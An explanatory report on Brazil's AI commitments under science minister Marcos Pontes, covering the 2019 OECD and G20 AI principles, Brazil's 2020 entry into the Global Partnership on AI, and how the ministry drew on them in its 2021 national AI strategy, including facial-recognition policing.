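# Brazil's international AI commitments under science minister Marcos Pontes, 2019 to 2022

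## The OECD and G20 principles that Brazil accepted in 2019

Marcos Pontes, a former air force pilot and the first Brazilian in space, was Brazil's science minister under President Jair Bolsonaro from 1 January 2019 to 31 March 2022. During his term, Brazil made several international commitments on artificial intelligence. In May 2019 it accepted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies that sets policy standards. In June 2019 it supported a version of the same principles in the G20, the group of large economies. In December 2020 it joined the Global Partnership on AI, in which governments and experts work on joint projects. None of the three commitments is legally binding on Brazil.

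Pontes's ministry ran research and innovation policy. Until mid-2020 it was the Ministry of Science, Technology, Innovation and Communications (MCTIC) and also ran telecommunications and broadcasting. Bolsonaro then created a separate communications ministry, and the science ministry became the MCTI. It kept AI policy and issued a national AI strategy in 2021. Brazil's foreign ministry, known as Itamaraty, conducts the country's dealings with other states and international bodies, so Pontes did not necessarily make the commitments that Brazil took on while he was minister.

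Brazil had its own reason to take OECD standards seriously, because it had applied for membership in 2017 and applicants must show how their laws and policies compare with the OECD's existing instruments. By March 2019 it had adhered to 73 OECD legal instruments, according to *Brazil's Candidacy for OECD Membership* (2019), a briefing from Casa Civil, the president's chief-of-staff office. In return for supporting the bid, the Trump administration wanted Brazil to give up the special treatment that developing countries get at the World Trade Organization. Brazil's upper house held a hearing on that bargain in June (Senado Federal, 2019). According to the Jornal do Tocantins, the government had expected Washington to formalize its support at an OECD meeting in May 2019, but this did not happen. The timing suggests that adhering to one more instrument was an easy way for Brazil to act like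 a member, but it does not show what its ministers had in mind.

### The OECD text of May 2019

On 22 May 2019, ministers meeting in Paris as the OECD Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), known as the OECD AI Principles. The OECD (2019) said in a press release that day that 36 member countries and six others supported the principles: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. They were the first policy guidelines on AI agreed between governments. Work on the text had begun before Bolsonaro took office, with an OECD committee setting up an expert group of just over 50 members in May 2018. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the committee approved the final draft in mid-March 2019, when Pontes had been minister for about ten weeks.

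The document's 2019 version opens by defining an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Systems may differ in how much autonomy they have. The definition is wide enough to cover a credit-scoring model, a program that ranks job applicants and a camera that recognises faces, whatever technique they use. The OECD also defines "AI actors" as those who play an active part in a system's life, including organisations that deploy or operate one. A city government that buys and uses an AI system is therefore an AI actor, as is the company that developed it.

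Five principles apply to everyone involved with AI. Under the first, "Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being", they should steer AI towards results that are good for people and the planet, such as less inequality and a healthier environment. Under the second, "Human-centred values and fairness", they should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values from a system's design to its retirement, and should build in safeguards, such as leaving room for a human to decide. This second principle covers privacy, equal treatment and labour rights.

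The principle of "transparency and explainability" comes closer than any other part of the document to giving individuals a right. It has four parts. The public should have a general understanding of AI systems. People should know when they are dealing with one, including at work. Those affected by a system should be able to understand its result, and those harmed by it should be able to contest that result using plain information about the factors and logic behind it.

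Under "robustness, security and safety", AI systems should function properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can later work out how an outcome came about. They should also manage risks such as bias and privacy breaches continuously. Under "accountability", the last principle, AI actors are responsible for the proper working of their systems and for respecting the other four principles, each according to its role.

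The document then turns to governments, with five recommendations:

- **Research.** Governments should consider long-term public spending on AI research, including research on its social, legal and ethical side, and on open datasets that are representative and protect privacy.
- **Digital ecosystem.** They should foster the infrastructure that AI needs and safe ways of sharing data, such as data trusts (bodies that look after data on other people's behalf).
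- **Policy environment.** They should help systems move from the laboratory into use, for example through trials in controlled settings, and should review their regulations to encourage innovation and competition.
- **Skills and work.** They should teach people to use AI and support workers who lose their jobs to it, and they should try to see that the gains are widely shared.
- **International co-operation.** They should share knowledge, work on common technical standards and develop comparable measures of progress.

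The principles use "should" for most of these actions and the weaker "should consider" for public investment in AI research, data trusts and controlled trials. A government that considered investing in AI research and decided against it would still have followed that recommendation as worded.

### What adherence commits a government to

An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, unlike a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. But the OECD says that practice gives Recommendations "great moral force" and that governments that adhere should "do their utmost" to implement them fully. Members that do not intend to comply usually abstain. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning that they state shared expectations without creating enforceable duties. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere, and Malta and Ukraine had joined the original six non-members by the time the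 OECD published a 2020 copy of the AI principles.

By adhering, Brazil accepted a recommendation to promote and implement the five principles and to carry the five recommendations into its national policies and international work, with special attention to small and medium-sized businesses. The OECD Council told its Committee on Digital Economy Policy to monitor implementation and to report within five years of adoption and regularly after that. The Recommendation does not require Brazil to file a report, meet a deadline or name a responsible authority, and it has no complaints procedure or penalties. If Brazil had done nothing, it would probably have faced embarrassment in committee and some awkward questions when the OECD examined its application. Those questions would matter to an applicant, and they were probably the strongest pressure that the Recommendation could put on Brazil.

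The OECD argued in 2019 that its texts have a good record despite being non-binding. It said that its privacy guidelines underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, and that its corporate governance principles have become an international benchmark. The OECD was judging its own influence, but the privacy example is fair. It also shows that the guidelines got their legal force from national legislatures, which bound companies by writing rules of that kind into law.

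### A worked example: facial recognition

Suppose that a Brazilian state police force connects the cameras in a bus station to software that compares passing faces with photographs of wanted people, and officers stop anyone the software identifies as a likely match. It is easy to apply the principles to this hypothetical case.

The software is an AI system under the 2019 definition because people give it the objective of finding particular individuals, it predicts which faces probably match theirs, and its predictions change what happens in the station. The police force is an AI actor because it operates the system, and the supplier is also an AI actor because it built the system.

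If the force takes the principles seriously, it should tell travellers that the cameras recognise faces. An officer should check a match before anyone acts on it, which is the "capacity for human determination" in the second principle. The force should find out whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, and keep checking once the system is live. It should log the image, the score and the decision for each match, so that there is a record when a woman misses her bus because the software misidentified her. She should also get an explanation that she can understand and use to challenge what happened.

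But the OECD principles leave open much of what people argue about in facial recognition. They set no maximum error rate, and they don't settle whether police need a judge's permission or a specific law, how long police may keep the images, or whether they should scan crowds in public places at all. The safeguards need only be "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art", and the police force will usually be the first to judge what is appropriate. One force might put up a sign and train its officers for an afternoon, while another publishes an independent audit every year. Both could say that they follow the principles, and the text would not settle whether either was right. The woman who missed her bus could not enforce the Recommendation in court and would need a Brazilian law to bring a case.

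It was reasonable to leave numbers out of the principles. Forty-odd governments with different legal systems were unlikely to agree on an error rate, and a text without numbers goes out of date more slowly. The third recommendation to governments does ask each country to review its own rules as they apply to AI. But without shared numerical standards, observers can learn very little from adherence alone about how a country treats the people its cameras record.

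### The G20 version of June 2019

Less than three weeks after Paris, on 8 and 9 June, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan. Their statement, G20 (2019), includes an annex titled "G20 AI Principles". *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes this as the G20's first agreement on AI principles. The G20's leaders welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit later that month.

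Most of the annex to the G20 ministers' statement is the OECD text, down to the sub-clauses, with American spelling. At the top of the annex, however, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without endorsing them. The support for the principles is also mild. In the body of the statement, the ministers commit themselves to a human-centred approach to AI "guided by" principles that they describe as non-binding, and they offer the rest as guidance for policy makers to consider.

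The G20 annex also omits the OECD's definitions of an AI system and an AI actor, although it uses both terms throughout. Unlike the OECD text, it does not call on governments to implement anything or require a committee to monitor and report on progress. The ministers agreed more generally to share information, partly through a G20 collection of digital policies.

The Tsukuba meeting added no obligation for Brazil, which had already accepted the same principles in Paris, along with the recommendations to governments that the G20 only noted. But at Tsukuba, six G20 countries that had not adhered to the OECD text also accepted the principles. These were China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. China, India, Russia and South Africa were at the time Brazil's partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies. After June 2019 a Brazilian official could cite the principles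 to any of the six as common ground, and nobody in Brazil could easily dismiss them as a rich countries' standard.

The wider membership may also explain the lighter wording. The annex keeps the OECD's language on human rights and democratic values, and China, Russia and Saudi Arabia supported it. Governments that disagree deeply about what those words require can still support a text that defines no terms and has no compliance checks. Their broad agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would treat the police cameras in the bus station the same way.

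### Who acted for Brazil

The public evidence does not show who represented Brazil in Paris. The OECD's press release lists the governments that signed up but not their delegates, and neither it nor the Recommendation mentions Pontes. Unless better evidence turns up, credit for the adherence belongs to the Brazilian government as a whole.

Brazil's representation at the G20 meeting in Tsukuba is clearer. *G20 茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合*, the record of the meeting by the host region, Ibaraki Prefecture, has a table of each country's chief representatives. Vitor Menezes, the telecommunications secretary at Pontes's ministry, represented Brazil in the digital economy session, which dealt with AI. Norberto Moretti, a senior official at Itamaraty, represented Brazil on trade. Pontes is not in the table. India, Canada and the United States also sent officials on the digital side, while China and Russia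 sent ministers. No source shows that Pontes had a personal role in either of the 2019 commitments.

In October 2020 the OECD launched two reviews of Brazil's digital and telecommunications policies. The foreign minister, Ernesto Araújo, opened the ceremony and greeted Pontes as one of the ministers present (*Address by Minister Ernesto Araújo at the releasing ceremony of OECD studies*). G20 digital ministers restated their support for the AI principles in July 2020 and again at Trieste, Italy, in August 2021. Slides from Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br (2021), show that Pontes went to Trieste with the communications minister, Fábio Faria. He spoke on two panels there and met the OECD's deputy secretary-general to discuss Brazil's place in the organisation. According to the MCTI, he brought up Brazil's work on building and revising OECD recommendations in science and technology.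 AI was among the subjects, though the MCTI's account does not mention the AI principles.

### The 2024 revision and Brazil's accession

The OECD has since changed the text that Brazil accepted. In November 2023 its Council replaced the definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition referred to objectives defined by human beings, while the new one allows objectives to be "explicit or implicit". It also adds "content" to the outputs, alongside predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it clearly covers programs that write text or make images. The OECD (2024) then delivered the five-year report on implementation, and ministers revised the principles on 3 May 2024.

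Some of the changes make the principles more demanding. There should now be ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and AI actors should address misinformation that AI amplifies. Another change loosened the principles, so that plain information about how a system reached its output is now expected only "where feasible and useful", a qualification that was not in the 2019 version. The OECD also relaxed its reporting timetable, with the next report due within five years of the revision and later ones at least every ten years. All of these changes came after Pontes had left office, and his ministry used the 2019 wording when it wrote its AI strategy.

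Brazil is still not a member of the OECD. The MCTI's bulletin of August 2021 described the country as already in the process of joining, but the OECD Council opened formal accession talks only in January 2022, two months before Pontes stepped down. Mauro Vieira, Brazil's foreign minister since 2023, is on the OECD's list of participants for the May 2024 meeting that revised the principles, and he spoke at the next year's meeting in a session on investment in the digital economy. The OECD's 2026 copy of the Recommendation lists 38 member countries. Brazil is not among them, but Colombia and Costa Rica, which also signed up to the principles as non-members in May 2019, now are.

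## Brazil's entry into the Global Partnership on AI in December 2020

Brazil joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, pronounced "gee-pay") on 4 December 2020, a year and a half after the G20 meeting in Tsukuba. This was its third AI commitment, following two texts it accepted in 2019. GPAI has meetings, a secretariat and research projects. It works on putting principles into practice and leaves writing them to others.

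### Where GPAI came from and how it worked

GPAI grew out of a joint statement on AI that Canada and France made in June 2018. *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, published by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (FCC Singapore), credits the launch to two years of work by French diplomats and their Canadian partners. The two countries held the G7 presidency in 2018 and 2019. At a forum in Paris in October 2019, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that GPAI would have two research centres and a secretariat at the OECD. According to FCC Singapore, the G7 countries agreed to go ahead at a meeting of science and technology ministers in May 2020.

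Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the partnership on 15 June 2020 and set out their aims in GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). India and Mexico were among the founders, but Brazil was not. The founders tied the partnership to the values in the OECD AI Principles and said they looked forward to working with other interested countries. They also wanted the experts to look immediately into how AI could help with COVID-19.

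Ministers or deputy ministers from all the members sat on GPAI's council, which set its direction and decided who could join. Below the council, a steering committee of five governments and six people from outside government drew up work plans. Macron (2020), in *Remarks by President Emmanuel Macron*, named the first five governments as Canada, France, Italy, Japan and the United States. Brazil therefore joined with a seat on the council but none on the steering committee.

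Experts did the research in four working groups. A centre in Montreal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and a centre in Paris supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. GPAI planned to have 100 to 150 experts in all, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). Governments could nominate experts, who served for three years as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. They volunteered six to eight hours a month and paid for their own travel unless their government or employer helped.

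### The admission on 4 December 2020

Brazil joined GPAI on 4 December 2020 with the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, the same day the council held its first meeting, according to Gov.pl's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. The British government later confirmed the four names in a parliamentary answer carried by Parallel Parliament. Canada hosted GPAI's first summit online on 3 and 4 December. Some weeks earlier, GPAI's slide deck *General Introduction* (2020) had announced that the founders were preparing a "next wave of members", including emerging and developing countries. Brazil was the only one of the four new members outside the European Union and GPAI's first member from South America.

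Poland's government marked the occasion with a news item that quoted a senior official and named the country's two experts. Brazil's government seems to have given it much less publicity. MCTI's (2020) daily bulletin of Monday 7 December, the first working day after the admission, did not mention GPAI. It covered free wi-fi in a poor district near Brasília, a small satellite and a new centre for assistive technology that Pontes had announced on the day the summit opened. The bulletin of 8 December did not mention GPAI either, although AI was one of its main subjects. It included an item on the national science week that Pontes was about to open, which had AI as its theme, and another on his views about how Brazilian industries were using the technology.

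The contents list of the *Resenha de Política Exterior do Brasil* (2021), the Ministério das Relações Exteriores' record of speeches and press notes for the second half of 2020, has no entry for GPAI. It does list Brazil becoming an observer at the International Transport Forum, a little-known OECD body, in July 2020.

There is no known statement by Pontes about the admission, though these documents do not rule out a short notice on a government website or a post on social media. Nothing shows whether he attended the council meeting or who spoke for Brazil there. The credit therefore belongs to the government as a whole, as it did in 2019.

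### What membership required

Under the procedure GPAI described in November 2021, a country applied with a letter explaining why it wanted to join, signed by a minister-level official or an ambassador. Brazil's letter could therefore have come from Pontes's ministry or from the foreign ministry (Itamaraty). Applicants also had to endorse the values in the OECD AI Principles, which Brazil had already done by adhering to the principles in May 2019.

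The steering committee then assessed the applicant's commitment to those values, how actively it promoted responsible AI at home and abroad, and the expertise available in its region. The council decided by a two-thirds majority. This description dates from a year after Brazil joined, and the first four applicants may have had a simpler process. Brazil's application and GPAI's assessment of it are not public, so it is impossible to tell how the council judged Brazil's record.

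Membership differed from adherence mostly in the work it involved. GPAI expected each member to fill a council seat, find experts and help pay for the secretariat, mainly through voluntary contributions. Other members would notice if a member sent nobody.

Membership did not require Brazil to change anything at home. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which the council approved eight months after Pontes left office, state that membership creates no legally binding rights or obligations. A police force using cameras in a bus station, for example, could continue to do so. Brazil could now suggest research subjects and see the results early, which might eventually help improve the rules for such cameras.

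The 2022 terms included a penalty that the OECD principles lack. Members could open a review of a country that seemed to be acting against the shared values, and ministers could then expel it by a two-thirds vote. Expulsion would be embarrassing, but the country would lose only its place in GPAI.

### The Brazilian experts and their work

The best-known Brazilian nominee was Anderson Soares, a professor at the Federal University of Goiás who headed its AI research centre. O Popular, a newspaper in his home state, reported that he was one of six Brazilian researchers whom the science ministry had nominated to GPAI's data governance "committee" for the next two years. It also reported that the foreign ministry, Itamaraty, was taking part. The article is undated but probably appeared in spring 2021, because it mentions a law from that year as published "at the end of March".

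The newspaper's figure of six doesn't match GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2021), which lists only two Brazilians in the group that November: Soares and Allan Feitosa of the Eldorado Research Institute. The ministry may have nominated six people across several groups, and the newspaper put them all into one. Or the ministry may have nominated six for data governance, and only two were appointed. The first explanation seems more likely, since no country had close to six people in that group, but the names and groups of the other four are unknown. The newspaper also gives a two-year term, while GPAI's rules specify three years.

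Soares told O Popular that the group might recommend changes to Brazil's new digital government law, which affects how companies can reuse public data, and that it would look for legal tools to bring countries' rules closer. The group's work in 2021 was more modest and more academic. Its members wrote up seven project ideas and took two projects forward, with start-up money from the Montreal centre and more from the British government. Outside institutes did much of the research.

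One project concerned data trusts, which the OECD's recommendations to governments also mention. For example, a few thousand patients who want researchers to use their medical records could have a trustee negotiate with hospitals and companies for them. The trustee would have a legal duty to act in the patients' interest. The Open Data Institute in Britain and the Aapti Institute in India surveyed 45 organisations and researchers building or studying such arrangements, and found that Europe and North America seemed to be driving many of the pilots. Aapti also compared the law in 11 jurisdictions and concluded that data trusts depend on people having rights over their data and on trustees having enforceable duties towards them. Such duties are most developed in common-law systems like England's, so Brazil, which has a civil-law system, could not simply copy an English data trust.

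The other project, on "data justice", examined who gains and who loses when organisations collect data for AI, and who is missing from the data. The Alan Turing Institute in London reviewed the literature and drafted questions for policymakers, developers and affected communities to ask. It planned to test them with 12 partner organisations, through 12 workshops and 120 interviews across Oceania, Asia, Africa and the Americas. The OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* lists the finished guides as published in March 2022, the month Pontes left office.

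Brazil's contribution to this work is unclear. The two projects had four leaders, from Britain, South Korea, South Africa and the United States. Soares and Feitosa belonged to a group of 35, including observers, and GPAI published the group's report as the experts' personal opinions. The co-chairs welcomed the energy and expertise of newcomers from Brazil and four other countries, but this is ordinary courtesy in an annual report. There is no sign that Brazil proposed a project, led one or hosted a GPAI meeting before Pontes's term ended, and the national AI strategy that his ministry issued in April 2021 does not mention the partnership.

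The firmest evidence of Brazilian activity in these years is that the ministry nominated people and at least two of them joined a working group. This was more than the OECD principles required of Brazil, and the ministry deserves credit for it, but it was also about the least a member of the partnership could do.

### What became of the membership

Brazil stayed in GPAI after Pontes left and after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva succeeded Bolsonaro as president in 2023. In August 2024 the science minister, Luciana Santos, received an invitation to GPAI's December meeting in Belgrade. MCTI's account of the invitation, *Minister invited to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence meeting in Belgrade* (2024), describes Brazil as having taken part in meetings "at a technical level" since joining, meaning through officials and experts, and as having contributed to projects, which it does not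 name. Santos herself spoke of "high-level technical meetings".

Santos also promised that from 2025 the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC), a federal research centre, would act as Brazil's national AI institute within GPAI. The laboratory's own AI institute had already begun to take part, and IIA-LNCC's *GPAI* lists it in the groups on responsible AI and the future of work. The OECD's later list of participants in the group where Soares and Feitosa had served, published beside its 2024 projects, no longer includes anyone from a Brazilian institution.

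By the summer of 2024, GPAI had 29 members, and its work overlapped with the OECD's work on AI. GPAI (2024) proposed combining the two under the GPAI name, partly to save money and avoid duplication, with OECD and GPAI countries "on an equal footing". The merger took place in July 2024, and the partnership now has 46 member countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

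Equal standing with OECD members in the partnership matters for Brazil because it is not in the OECD itself. The entry conditions have become stricter. A new applicant must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, win the agreement of every existing member and pay €20,000 a year.

GPAI held its annual Innovation Workshop in Rio de Janeiro on 19 and 20 May 2026, the first in Latin America. About 60 international experts met at a federal physics institute to discuss AI literacy, international governance, the use of local knowledge in research, and how to train AI on a wider range of languages and cultures. The LNCC's institute and the science ministry organised the event locally, and 27 Brazilian researchers and experts took part, according to IIA-LNCC's *Rio de Janeiro Hosted the GPAI Innovation Workshop 2026* (2026).

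The organisers presented the workshop as proof of Brazil's growing leadership in AI. IIA-LNCC describes it as one of the independent activities that GPAI's coordinators continued after the merger to preserve their intellectual freedom. It was a meeting of experts; the ministers' council had met three months earlier in New Delhi.

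## How the ministry used the commitments in its 2021 AI strategy

Pontes's ministry wrote Brazil's national AI strategy, known by its Portuguese initials as the EBIA, and Pontes signed it. The strategy is therefore better evidence of how he and his staff used international principles than the three commitments are. The ministry issued it in April 2021 and replaced the text that July. The strategy refers to the OECD repeatedly, whereas Pontes's known statements about AI policy from 2019 mention neither the OECD nor the G20.

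### What Pontes and the ministry said in 2019

The ministry used some of the principles' vocabulary before Brazil accepted them. On 24 April 2019, a month before the OECD's meeting in Paris, the ministry's director for digital technology, José Gontijo, prepared slides on AI for the lower house of Congress. They included the words "safe, transparent and responsible" alongside quality of life, start-ups and competitiveness (Gontijo 2019). The OECD had finished its draft by then and Gontijo may have seen it, but these words were also common in AI policy worldwide.

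Later that year Pontes said at the national science week that AI guidelines would be out by the end of 2019. "The goal is for Brazil not to lag behind in this area", he said, according to The Rio Times' *Minister Advocates Artificial Intelligence Leadership for Brazil*. The year ended with a public consultation instead, and the strategy came out 16 months later.

The consultation opened on 12 December 2019, the day a UNESCO forum on AI began at the University of São Paulo. The ministry and Itamaraty were among the organisers. Pontes told the forum that AI was a powerful tool but "must be under human decision and command", which is close to the OECD's second principle. He also said countries should look for solutions together and promoted the new consultation. Cetic.br's *Regional AI Forum in Latin America and the Caribbean Expands Reflection on* (2019) reports no remark by him on the OECD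 or the G20, although an OECD representative spoke on another panel.

Pontes may have mentioned the commitments, since a conference report leaves out most of what a minister says. The ministry certainly knew the texts when it drafted the strategy. According to a footnote in the strategy, the ministry consulted the G20 ministers' statement on 9 December 2019, three days before the forum.

### The consultation

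The ministry took public comments on the strategy through a government website until 3 March 2020 and received about 1,000. *Síntese da Contribuição para Consulta Pública*, a summary of the consumer group Idec's submission, identifies the ministry's telecommunications secretariat as the office in charge. The secretariat's head had represented Brazil at Tsukuba six months earlier. The ministry lost responsibility for telecommunications in 2020, and the finished strategy carries the name of its entrepreneurship and innovation secretariat.

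Participants could comment on draft texts and discussion questions under nine themes, and reply to one another. One question was which ethical principles Brazil should observe. Brazil had already accepted five such principles in Paris seven months earlier, but the ministry may have wanted to know how to adapt them or what to add.

In its 2020 submission, *Contribuições para a Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, the technology policy institute ITS Rio said that Brazil could draw on many existing declarations but should adjust them to its own circumstances. The institute had compared 20 national strategies and relied on a Harvard survey of AI principles from around the world. It wanted the strategy to borrow from Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD), whose principles include transparency, security and non-discrimination. It considered these principles suitable for AI systems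 even where no personal data was involved. ITS Rio also favoured guidance on creating a specialised AI authority. The 2021 strategy proposes ethics committees inside organisations and an observatory, but no general AI authority.

The ministry also hired a consultant through a cooperation project with UNESCO. The consultant sent academics a questionnaire on subjects including ethical principles and the use of AI in policing. Ministry staff also compared strategies from other countries. In March 2020, soon after the consultation closed, the ministry made AI a priority for its research and technology projects until 2023.

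### What the strategy takes from the OECD and the G20

The strategy appeared in the official gazette on 9 April 2021. According to MCTI's *Ministro Marcos Pontes celebra 60 anos do voo de Yuri Gagarin* (2021), a ministry bulletin, Pontes called its publication the realisation of a dream and said he had been talking about these technologies since the transition between governments. He also talked about plans for eight AI research centres. The bulletin's short item does not mention the OECD, the G20 or GPAI.

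On 13 July Pontes signed an ordinance that replaced the strategy's text. MCTI (2021) gives no reason for the change and does not list the amendments. The structure seems to have stayed the same. Gontijo's slides, *Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial*, dated five days before the new ordinance, describe the April strategy with the same three stages of preparation and six objectives as the July text. It is unclear how much the wording changed.

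According to the July text, the strategy rests on the five OECD principles, which are listed correctly. An earlier passage, which summarises the OECD Recommendation and notes Brazil's adherence to it, covers only four, omitting accountability. This was probably an oversight, since the strategy later discusses accountability at length. The illustrated edition, MCTI's *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2021), adds a quotation from the OECD's secretary-general, Ángel Gurría, about AI's "extraordinary benefits".

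The ministry said it chose the strategy's nine themes, or axes, "in light of" the OECD guidelines. The axes on research, skills, the workforce and international matters do correspond to OECD recommendations to governments. But the OECD text has no section on the use of AI in public services or on policing, which has its own axis in the strategy. The ministry had also settled on all nine axes before it opened them to public consultation.

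The strategy adopts the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system and adds a model from another OECD publication, in which a system has sensors, operational logic and actuators. In the bus station from the earlier example, the camera would be the sensor, the face-matching program the logic, and the alarm on an officer's phone the actuator. When the officer stops someone, the scene in front of the camera changes and the cycle starts again.

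The OECD's influence is most visible in the axis on research, where the ministry summarises the OECD's advice on funding research and open datasets, and on moving systems from the laboratory into use. The summary is slightly firmer on funding than the OECD's advice, which was only that governments should consider public investment. The ministry copied three of the seven actions that follow word for word from this summary, without deciding how to carry them out: an environment for research that is free of bias, better interoperability and common standards, and an "agile transition" from research to operation.

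The strategy gives much less space to the G20 principles. It lists them second, after the OECD's, among eight international texts on AI ethics. It mentions them only once more, to say that a human-centred "Society of the Future" is among the G20's guidelines. None of the strategy's actions depends on the G20 text.

### The five principles beside the strategy's actions

The strategy contains 73 actions, and some add much more to the principles than others. Many begin with verbs such as "encourage" and "promote". Only one action, to use AI in at least 12 federal public services by 2022, has a deadline.

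**Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** One action is to share the benefits of AI as widely as possible and promote equal opportunities between regions and industries, which adds almost nothing to the principle. Others are more specific. The OECD had asked for special attention to small and medium-sized firms, and the ministry wanted to use Brasil Mais, an existing business programme, to help them adopt AI. It also wanted more diverse development teams, and cited an estimate that women were only 14% of Brazil's AI professionals. No action deals with the environment, although the principle covers it.

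**Human-centred values and fairness.** Here too, one action repeats the OECD by calling for AI systems to respect human rights, democratic values and diversity. But the strategy also adds to the OECD principles by proposing ethical requirements in public procurement. Its example is a limit on false positives (matches with the wrong person) in facial recognition software that public bodies buy, although the ministry did not specify the limit.

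Figures in one of the strategy's footnotes show how much would depend on how a tender defined that limit. During a four-day street festival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, in 2019, cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces and the software raised 903 alerts. Police carried out 18 warrants and arrested 15 people, so fewer than 4% of the alerts led to a warrant being carried out or an arrest. Even if every alert had been wrong, the software would have misidentified about 0.07% of the faces. It would have met a limit on misidentifications of 0.1% of all faces scanned, but would probably have failed a requirement that half of its alerts be correct.

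**Transparency and explainability.** The general action on transparency repeats the OECD's phrase "responsible disclosure" without adding to it. The axes on public services and policing are more useful to people harmed by an AI system. They call for quick investigation of complaints about AI decisions that violate rights, published statistics on surveillance, and ways for people under surveillance to respond to it.

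The ministry was less supportive of explanations than the OECD was in 2019. It warned that too much information about an algorithm could confuse people and expose trade secrets, and that some systems cannot produce an explanation for a particular result. In those cases it suggested audits, records of how the system reached its decision, and openness about what the system can do. The ministry's reservation was not unusual, since the OECD softened its own wording on explanations in 2024.

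**Robustness, security and safety.** Several actions call for a quality-control policy for training data, representative datasets and open-source tools that detect discriminatory patterns. The ministry also proposed voluntary standards for managing risk. But no action deals specifically with robustness in the ordinary sense, which is whether a system keeps working under attack or in unusual conditions.

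On accountability, the strategy suggests that organisations train their staff, appoint people to check compliance with the principles, and give employees a way to raise concerns. It also encourages them to set up ethics committees. The most substantial actions are again about policing. The ministry wanted supervisors to monitor the use of AI in public security, and it wanted agencies to produce a data protection impact report before they start using AI for surveillance. The report would set out the risks to the people whose data the agency collects and how the agency would address them.

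The ministry had good reason to concentrate on the police. It cited a study of 151 arrests made with facial recognition in four states between March and October 2019. The researchers knew the race of 42 of the people arrested, and 90.5% of those were Black. These figures do not prove that the software was at fault, because they leave out who was on the wanted lists and where police put the cameras, but they show why a police force should have to examine those choices before it uses the system.

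If the police at the bus station took all these actions, the woman who missed her bus would be better off than under the OECD principles alone, because the police would have assessed the risks beforehand, a supervisor would be watching them, and she would have somewhere to complain. But the strategy only "encourages" agencies to write impact reports. It is also a ministerial ordinance, not a law passed by Congress, and state police forces do not answer to the science minister.

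### The argument against early regulation

The ministry's position was that Brazil should study the effects of AI in different sectors and avoid regulation that might needlessly limit innovation or the use of AI. It gave several reasons:

- AI changes quickly, so rules about it are complicated to write and soon go out of date.
- Nobody yet fully understood what the technology could do, and developers needed incentives to find out.
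- Brazil was adopting AI gradually, and the LGPD, which had recently come into force, already dealt with several of the problems.
- Rules for one particular technology could overlap with existing law and leave companies unsure which rules applied.

The ministry accepted regulation where it was unavoidable, but said that lawmakers should build on existing law and regulate by principles and results. It also wanted them to weigh risks against benefits with the individual at the centre, assess the effects in context, and give interested parties enough time to contribute. Elsewhere in the strategy, the ministry endorsed the precautionary principle for high-risk uses, such as life-and-death decisions in health care and the monitoring of public spaces, and said that regulation should be proportionate to the risk.

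In one of its examples, someone must be able to correct the mistake if facial recognition at a border wrongly turns a traveller away, but nobody needs to intervene if a screen in a shop misjudges a young professional's age and shows an advertisement for pensioners.

The OECD text supports part of this argument. Its third recommendation favours controlled trials and a review of existing rules to encourage innovation. The strategy accordingly proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision. But the OECD does not ask governments to avoid making new rules, and a review might well find that a country needs more. Some of the principles are also hard to put into practice without law. Under one principle, for example, people harmed by an AI system should be able to contest its result, but a company has little reason to let them unless someone can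 force it to.

The ministry's caution was therefore its own policy choice, which the OECD text allowed but did not require. The ministry did not claim otherwise, and it cited no source for its advice that governments should reflect before adopting new laws.

Under the LGPD, someone who is refused credit by a bank's software can request a review of the decision and ask for the criteria behind it, subject to trade secrets. If the bank refuses to give them, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination. It was sensible to see how well those rules worked before adding others. But the LGPD largely excludes public security, as the ministry acknowledged, so the same argument fails for police cameras, where a mistake can put someone in jail. To fill this gap, the ministry called for a separate law on data protection in policing, the only new law clearly called for in the strategy's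 actions. A committee of jurists was already working on a draft for the lower house.

### International aspects and the absence of GPAI

The ministry begins the axis on international aspects with the OECD principles, which it says 42 countries, including Brazil, have adhered to. That number was correct in May 2019 but out of date by the time the strategy appeared. The ministry also describes UNESCO's work on ethics and education, and study groups on AI in 5G networks and medicine at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency.

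The strategy then says Brazil should be "proactive" in international discussions and cooperate more through BRICS, IBSA (a forum of India, Brazil and South Africa) and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. This axis does not mention the G20. All the BRICS countries had accepted the G20's AI principles, so these would have been an obvious place to start.

The strategy then lists only four actions for Brazil: help its institutions take part in international bodies that promote ethical AI, exchange experts, export Brazilian AI systems and develop platforms for sharing information. Brazil could have used GPAI for at least the first two, but the July text does not mention it, even in the notes. There is no sign that the ministry removed a reference to it between April and July.

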